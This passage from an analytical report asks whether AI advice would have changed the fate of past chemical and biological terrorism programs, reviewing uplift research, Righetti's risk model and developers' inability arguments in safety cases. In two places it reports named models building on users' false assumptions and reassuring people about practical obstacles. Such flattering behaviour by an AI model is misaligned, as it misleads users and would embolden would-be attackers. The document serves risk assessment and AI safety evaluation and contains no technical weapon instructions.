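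## Would better advice have changed the outcomes?

Historians can ask what stopped each group and whether anyone's advice could have removed that obstacle, but they can't test how Aum's first attacks would have gone with a chatbot's help.

### What stood in the way

| Case | Kind of planning error | Main obstacle | Did the group lack advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshees | Means that did not serve the aim; steps in the wrong order | Unreachable aim | No. It had lawyers, and most of the relevant facts were public |
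| Aum, biological | No proper checks; no learning from failure | Lack of practice, made worse by bad management | Partly. Nobody could teach Endo, but colleagues doubted his product |
| Aum, chemical | Expansion too early; warnings ignored | Bad management | No. Takizawa had warned Murai |
| Al-Qaeda, anthrax | Too few resources for the aim, if the aim was serious | Lack of practice | Partly. The leaders knew they needed a specialist |
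| Islamic State, chemical | None clear | None of the four; the group lost its territory | No sign of it |
| R.I.S.E. | Means that did not serve the aim | Unreachable aim | Nobody is known to have questioned the aim |
| Minnesota Patriots Council | No settled plan | Bad management, in the form of indecision | No sign of it |
| Cologne | Aim far beyond the means | Unclear; police stopped the plot | No. Contacts advised him online |
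| Gujarat (allegations only) | Unknown | Unclear; police stopped the alleged plot | Police allege a foreign handler |

Lack of advice is not the main obstacle in any row, though several of these entries are debatable, especially those for the small plots that police ended early. In the four best-documented programs (the Rajneeshees', Aum's two and al-Qaeda's), someone in the group already knew much of what the leaders needed to hear, or could easily have found it out.

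The record probably understates how often groups lacked a fact they needed, though. Someone whose warning was ignored may later tell an interviewer about it, but no member can report that the group missed a fact if none of them knew it. People also tend to remember having seen a failure coming, and Nakagawa was recalling events at least 15 years old. A group may therefore have needed advice in ways no one can now detect, and some researchers believe Endo needed it.

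### Sandbrink's argument from Endo

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, the Oxford researcher Sandbrink (2023) used Endo as an example of how a chatbot might help a weapons program. One theory of Aum's failure is that Endo did not understand a basic point about the agent he was trying to make. When Sandbrink asked ChatGPT about this point in June 2023, it readily explained it. Sandbrink also suggests that Endo might have succeeded in his later anthrax work if an AI assistant had given him tailored instructions and helped him find his mistakes. He thinks chatbots might also have helped al-Qaeda's Rauf.

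A chatbot might have helped Endo even though the point he may have missed was in the open literature, which he could read. Sandbrink argues that a language model, unlike a library or a search engine, can combine many sources, pitch the result at the reader's level, and raise matters the reader did not know to ask about. The last ability would be important for someone like Endo, because people rarely look up what they have misunderstood.

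The argument still depends on several uncertain steps. It assumes that Endo didn't know the point, which is only a hypothesis. He would have had to describe his work to the chatbot well enough for it to identify the gap, and then he would have had to believe the answer and be able to act on it. Bleek thinks other obstacles would very likely have stopped him anyway. Sandbrink acknowledges that Aum also failed for other reasons and calls the risks he describes largely speculative.

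Rauf is a weaker example. He was already a microbiologist, and in his letters he complained about money and about failing to get what he needed. A chatbot could have taught him more about his subject, but he doesn't seem to have thought a lack of knowledge was his problem.

Sandbrink makes two further points that do not depend on any one man's mistakes. If AI makes laboratory work look easier, more people may attempt it, which makes it more likely that one attempt succeeds. And if AI agents can eventually do much of the scientific work, a program will need fewer people. Coordinating large teams in secret hampered the Soviet and Iraqi programs, and a program with three members would have much less to coordinate.

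### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Sandbrink's argument explains how AI could help, but not how much. Righetti (2025), who works at the AI policy research institute GovAI, tried to estimate the size of the effect in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He considered one narrow scenario, in which one to five people, acting for no organization or state, make a known virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

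His model multiplies six quantities:

*expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D*

*A* is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money. *L* is the share who could do the laboratory work under good conditions. Of those people, *O* is the share who could also manage everything outside the laboratory, such as getting materials and avoiding arrest. *R* is the share who would try in a given year. *E* is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and *D* is the number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimates *A*, *L*, *O* and *R* separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else.

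He then supposes that AI becomes good at coaching people in both laboratory work and operations. In this scenario, a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10 percent of science graduates to complete the laboratory work, and a panel of experts rates the attack plans it helps people write as satisfactory. The number of people who could make such a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises less steeply, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups whose members rarely want to try. These estimates assume nobody adds new safeguards.

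| Yearly chance of an epidemic (90% range) | Today | With AI help in the laboratory and operations |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| All 11 reviewers, median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| The six subject experts, median | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |

Righetti's central figures amount to one epidemic in about 670 years today and one in about 95 years with AI. The ranges are wide enough to overlap, so someone could accept his method and still believe today's risk is higher than the risk he expects with AI.

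The reviewers were six specialists and five superforecasters, people with a strong record in prediction contests. Their agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because they read a draft of his reasoning and estimates before giving their own. He accepts that this may have anchored them. For some quantities, individual reviewers gave ranges that did not overlap, and the median does not show this disagreement.

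The model also does not isolate planning. The closest quantity is operational success, *O*, which Righetti leaves unchanged when he adds AI because he expects two effects to roughly cancel. AI would improve people's operations, but those who could do the laboratory work only with AI would be less capable in general than the few who can do it now. Planning help therefore keeps *O* from falling, but the model includes no separate estimate of how much. The starting value is also unsettled, since Righetti puts *O* for science graduates at 26, 33 and 50 percent in different places.

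The increase therefore comes from better laboratory work and from more people trying. Righetti doubles the share of science graduates who would try, assuming that a better chance of success would attract some of them. Without that doubling and a similar one for people with no science degree, his central values give a yearly risk of roughly 0.7 percent instead of about 1 percent. He estimated how many people would try by comparing such attacks with other rare crimes, including attempts to kill American presidents, and he rates the evidence on this as poor.

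None of the groups in the table of cases fits Righetti's scenario. Aum, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State were too large, and the smaller groups are not known to have tried to make a virus. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them. Chan and colleagues expect organized groups to be better at turning information into a working capability, because they can pool skills and facilities. If they are right, a model limited to lone attackers leaves out the people best able to use good advice.

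### The reply from tacit knowledge and organization

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people who make claims like Sandbrink's overrate information. She points out that people have said since the 1980s that one new technology after another would let amateurs make biological weapons. Those false alarms are a reason to doubt the next one, but not a very strong one, because the earlier technologies could not answer a beginner's questions.

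Her main argument is that even correct written instructions leave things out. They describe work done in one place by particular people, and someone elsewhere has to adapt them. The Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk, for example, ended up with a weapon that differed from the one its designers had sent. An AI model saves less work than it appears to, because even an expert must test its suggestions in a laboratory.

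She also objects that most threat assessments stop at the first stage, the design of an agent. Turning an agent into a weapon takes further stages, each of which needs different skills and can spoil the work of the one before. The American and Soviet programs both sometimes failed partway through, despite their money and staff. She wants analysts to ask which stage a new tool makes easier, whether the benefit carries over to the next stage, and what new expertise using the tool requires.

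Sandbrink and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagree most directly about communal tacit knowledge. Sandbrink says it emerges when people from different fields combine their knowledge. He thinks an AI model trained on the literature of all those fields might supply some of it, but would do little for manual skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley means something that a team creates by working together and tends to lose when it breaks up. A model could not learn this from text, because nobody has written it down. The two may be describing different things, in which case both could be right.

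Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's historical evidence is old, and Righetti reports that some experts object to relying on cases from the 1980s and 1990s because laboratory methods have since become simpler. The experts he interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought even a trained biologist would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses and patience. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats this as a question for experiment, since a written test cannot show whether a model has taught someone a practical skill. The largest such experiment so far, by Hong and colleagues, supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view of novices when they use mid-2025 models. Its main measure did not show a rise close to the ten points in Righetti's scenario, though the tasks were different.

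Kempkey and colleagues apply the point about laboratory work to combat. They think fighters from a war zone bring tacit knowledge of using weapons under real conditions, which people cannot get from an AI model. Boko Haram's foreign trainers may have brought both.

### Asking, listening and telling the truth

Both sides assume that somebody consults the adviser honestly and takes the answer seriously. Few of the leaders in these cases behaved like that.

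Al-Zawahiri's case comes closest to one where better advice would have changed the outcome, because he knew he needed a specialist and would probably have used a chatbot if he had thought it safe. Sheela and Asahara might have asked a chatbot only how to carry out plans they had already made, as Boko Haram's commanders did with their motorcycles.

Whether the leaders would have listened to better advice is harder to predict. Murai overruled Takizawa about the equipment that caught fire, but Takizawa was his subordinate, and people sometimes accept advice from a stranger that they would reject from a junior colleague. A chatbot is neither a subordinate nor a rival, and a leader could consult it privately and change his mind without admitting that anyone had corrected him. That is a real advantage over human advisers, but there is no evidence that it would have been enough to persuade Asahara,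 whose followers believed he was fully enlightened.

The adviser would also have needed true information. In Aum, al-Qaeda and the Oregon commune, leaders apparently received false reports from their own people. A leader who passed such reports to an AI model would have received plans that were sensible but relied on a weapon the group did not have. A model that builds on a user's false assumptions, as Claude Mythos Preview tended to, might have made the leader more confident.

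A subordinate or a non-specialist could instead have used a chatbot to check a specialist's claims. Joyu might have learned what evidence to ask Endo for. Asahara did eventually lose faith in the biological program, so bad results could change his mind, and a private second opinion might have changed it years sooner. This seems the most plausible way for advice to have changed Aum's course. Someone in the inner circle would only have had to be suspicious enough to ask and brave enough to repeat the answer, but Nakagawa was already suspicious and the attacks continued.

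### Advice on management

In *Barriers to bioweapons*, an article that preceded her book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) attributes a program's success to intangible factors such as how leaders organize work and manage people. She found that these factors constrained Aum in the same way as they constrained state programs. Her critics could use this emphasis on organization, because much of what people know about management is already in writing, unlike the feel for a living culture. A chatbot can readily tell a manager to test a product before expanding production, or to let the person who understands the work choose the staff.

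So advice may affect tacit knowledge and organization quite differently, though she presents them together as barriers to AI's influence. If poor management was half of Aum's problem, as Bleek's judgement of its bungling suggests, an adviser might have helped with that half.

Better advice would probably have helped only a little. Management advice was cheap and plentiful in 1990, and Aum was rich enough to buy as much as it wanted. An adviser can explain how secrecy hinders learning but can't remove the need for it, because the more members who see the results, the more there are who could inform the police. Asahara's programs also depended on obedience, so he could not have managed them more openly without risking his own position.

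But even a small improvement in management could matter, because bad management affects every part of a project at once.

### Why one stage is seldom enough

Suppose a project has four stages and succeeds only if all of them do. The stages stand for nothing in particular, and the numbers are invented. If *p₁* is the chance of getting through the first stage, *p₂* the chance of getting through the second after the first has gone well, and so on, then

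*P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄*

| What changes | Chances at the four stages | Successes per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20%, 20%, 20%, 1% | 8 |
| The first stage becomes certain | 100%, 20%, 20%, 1% | 40 |
| The first three stages double | 40%, 40%, 40%, 1% | 64 |
| All four stages double | 40%, 40%, 40%, 2% | 128 |
| The first three double and the last rises to 20% | 40%, 40%, 40%, 20% | 1,280 |

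Perfect advice on the first stage multiplies the chance of success by five, but adds only 32 successes in 100,000 attempts. The gain equals the improvement in the first stage's chance of success multiplied by *p₂ × p₃ × p₄*, which is 0.0004 here. The low chance of success at the last stage keeps the gain small, however good the first-stage advice is.

A modest improvement at every stage has a larger effect. Doubling all four chances of success multiplies the number of successes by 16, although no single stage becomes easy. If something also removes the worst bottleneck, the number rises 160-fold, and the advice on the first three stages, which previously added 56 successes, now adds over a thousand.

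Righetti's model shows the same pattern. Its baseline is about 2,000 expected deaths a year. If only the science graduates' success rate in the laboratory rises to 10 percent, the figure stays below 10,000. If only the share of them willing to try rises to one in a million, it stays below 33,000. If both rise, it exceeds 100,000. The experts he interviewed compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together stop most things from getting through.

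Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Sandbrink and Righetti could all accept the table and disagree only about which row describes the next few years. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes that at least one stage stays close to zero for anyone without years of practice, which would make planning uplift for novices nearly worthless. Sandbrink and Righetti expect AI to improve several stages together, since the same model can advise on all of them.

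In real projects, unlike in the example, the chances of success at each stage are linked, because a leader who neglects checks at one stage will probably neglect them at the next. A group can also repeat a stage it has failed. Repeating stages did little to help Aum's biological program because its leaders never worked out what had gone wrong. Even advice that only helped a group diagnose its failures could therefore make every later attempt more likely to succeed.

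### Giving up or switching weapons

Good advice does not always improve a bad project, because an honest adviser might convince a group that its plan is hopeless.

Many people who consider such weapons would need little persuading to give up. Righetti estimates that only about a third of would-be attackers who put in one month's effort would continue for three months, and about 8 percent would last a year. These estimates draw on past plots, a survey of experts and a few comparisons with ordinary life, such as how long people keep up a gym membership. The experts' forecasts imply that most of the science graduates who could succeed without AI would be among those who persist for at least a year. To help the majority, who would quit sooner, AI would have to make the work much faster or keep them from giving up. A chatbot might keep them going by always offering another suggestion after a failure,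 even if it gave them no new facts.

Advice could raise or lower the total risk. Suppose 100 groups start a project, each with a 1 percent chance of success, for an average of one success. If a frank adviser persuades 90 of them to stop and raises the chance for the other ten to 5 percent, the average falls to half a success. If a flattering adviser draws in 300 groups and raises each one's chance to 2 percent, the average rises to six. The frank adviser gives better advice and leaves the world safer, at least from this kind of weapon. A model's habits partly determine which adviser it resembles, and reviewers found that Claude Mythos 5.1 tended to reassure people about practical obstacles.

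Groups that give up one weapon often pick up another, as in many of the abandoned plots Binder found. According to Bleek, Aum's chemical program ultimately replaced its failed biological one, so an adviser who talked Asahara out of the biological work in 1990 would have freed money and people for the chemical program. Stratfor's *The Japanese Death Cult's String of Futility* (2018) emphasizes how little Aum got for years of effort and tens of millions of dollars when guns and explosives were easier to obtain. A competent adviser could have made the same comparison for Asahara.

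Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion piece by the defense analyst Ryan Brobst, argues that AI is most likely to help with conventional attacks. Brobst writes that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major reasons why terrorist attacks fail, and that better information can overcome both. He compares pairs of conventional attacks with very different death tolls and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. The attackers in each pair also differed in other ways, so his comparisons don't establish the cause. But his conclusion fits the known cases of chatbot use, which mostly involve conventional weapons.

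Whether society gains when a plotter switches plans depends on what he gives up. A plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100,000 people has the same expected death toll as one that is certain to kill 100. Most governments would rather face the second, which they know how to handle.

### What inability arguments have to show

An inability argument for a model that advises people usually rests on a claim about what those people can't do. For example, a developer may say that its model can improve plans but that novices still have almost no chance of completing the laboratory work. Checking whether that is still true requires trials with people, because harder tests of the model don't measure what novices can do in a laboratory. Someone has to repeat the trials, because another company's product or a simpler laboratory method could raise novices' chance of success without any change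 to the developer's model.

The same argument fails for users who already have the skill. An experienced scientist might have a 20 percent chance of completing the last stage in the example from the start, and better planning would then raise the overall chance of success by twenty times as many percentage points as it would for the novice. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for different kinds of users and levels of expertise. They add that even a modest improvement could have a large absolute effect for a state or an equally well-resourced group, although the relative uplift may be small. They also single out insiders, who can get around checks on identity and authorization. A finding that a model barely helps undergraduates is therefore weak evidence of how much it would help an expert like the man the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

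A developer also cannot count on bad leadership. Asahara and Sheela wasted good advice, but a safety case that assumed other leaders would do the same would rely on luck, because leaders' failings are not properties of an AI model. Anthropic's reliance on its models' weak strategic judgement is different because the company can at least test that judgement. The tests would have to include whether a model can recognise failure. A model that cannot devise a workable plan might still manage the simpler task of telling a group that its product is harmless, which Aum's biological program badly needed someone to do.

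That possibility makes the results of such tests hard to interpret. A developer may count a model's answer as safe if it says that a plan won't work, and often it will be, because the person asking gives up. But a more determined person will treat the answer as a correction and try again, and someone else will ask about explosives instead. A developer can't claim to have discouraged people without knowing what they did next, and a trial that ends with a graded plan doesn't record that.

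Single thresholds have a similar weakness. In Righetti's scenario, a model counts as an operations coach once a panel gives a satisfactory rating to plans that people wrote with its help. A model could meet that threshold and barely change the risk if the chance of success at the laboratory stage stays near zero. Another model could fall just short of every threshold and still improve each stage a little, which in the invented example raised the overall chance of success more than making one stage certain. A developer whose inability argument treats each stage separately would clear the second model, so the developer also has to estimate the combined effect of the small improvements when one person receives all of them.
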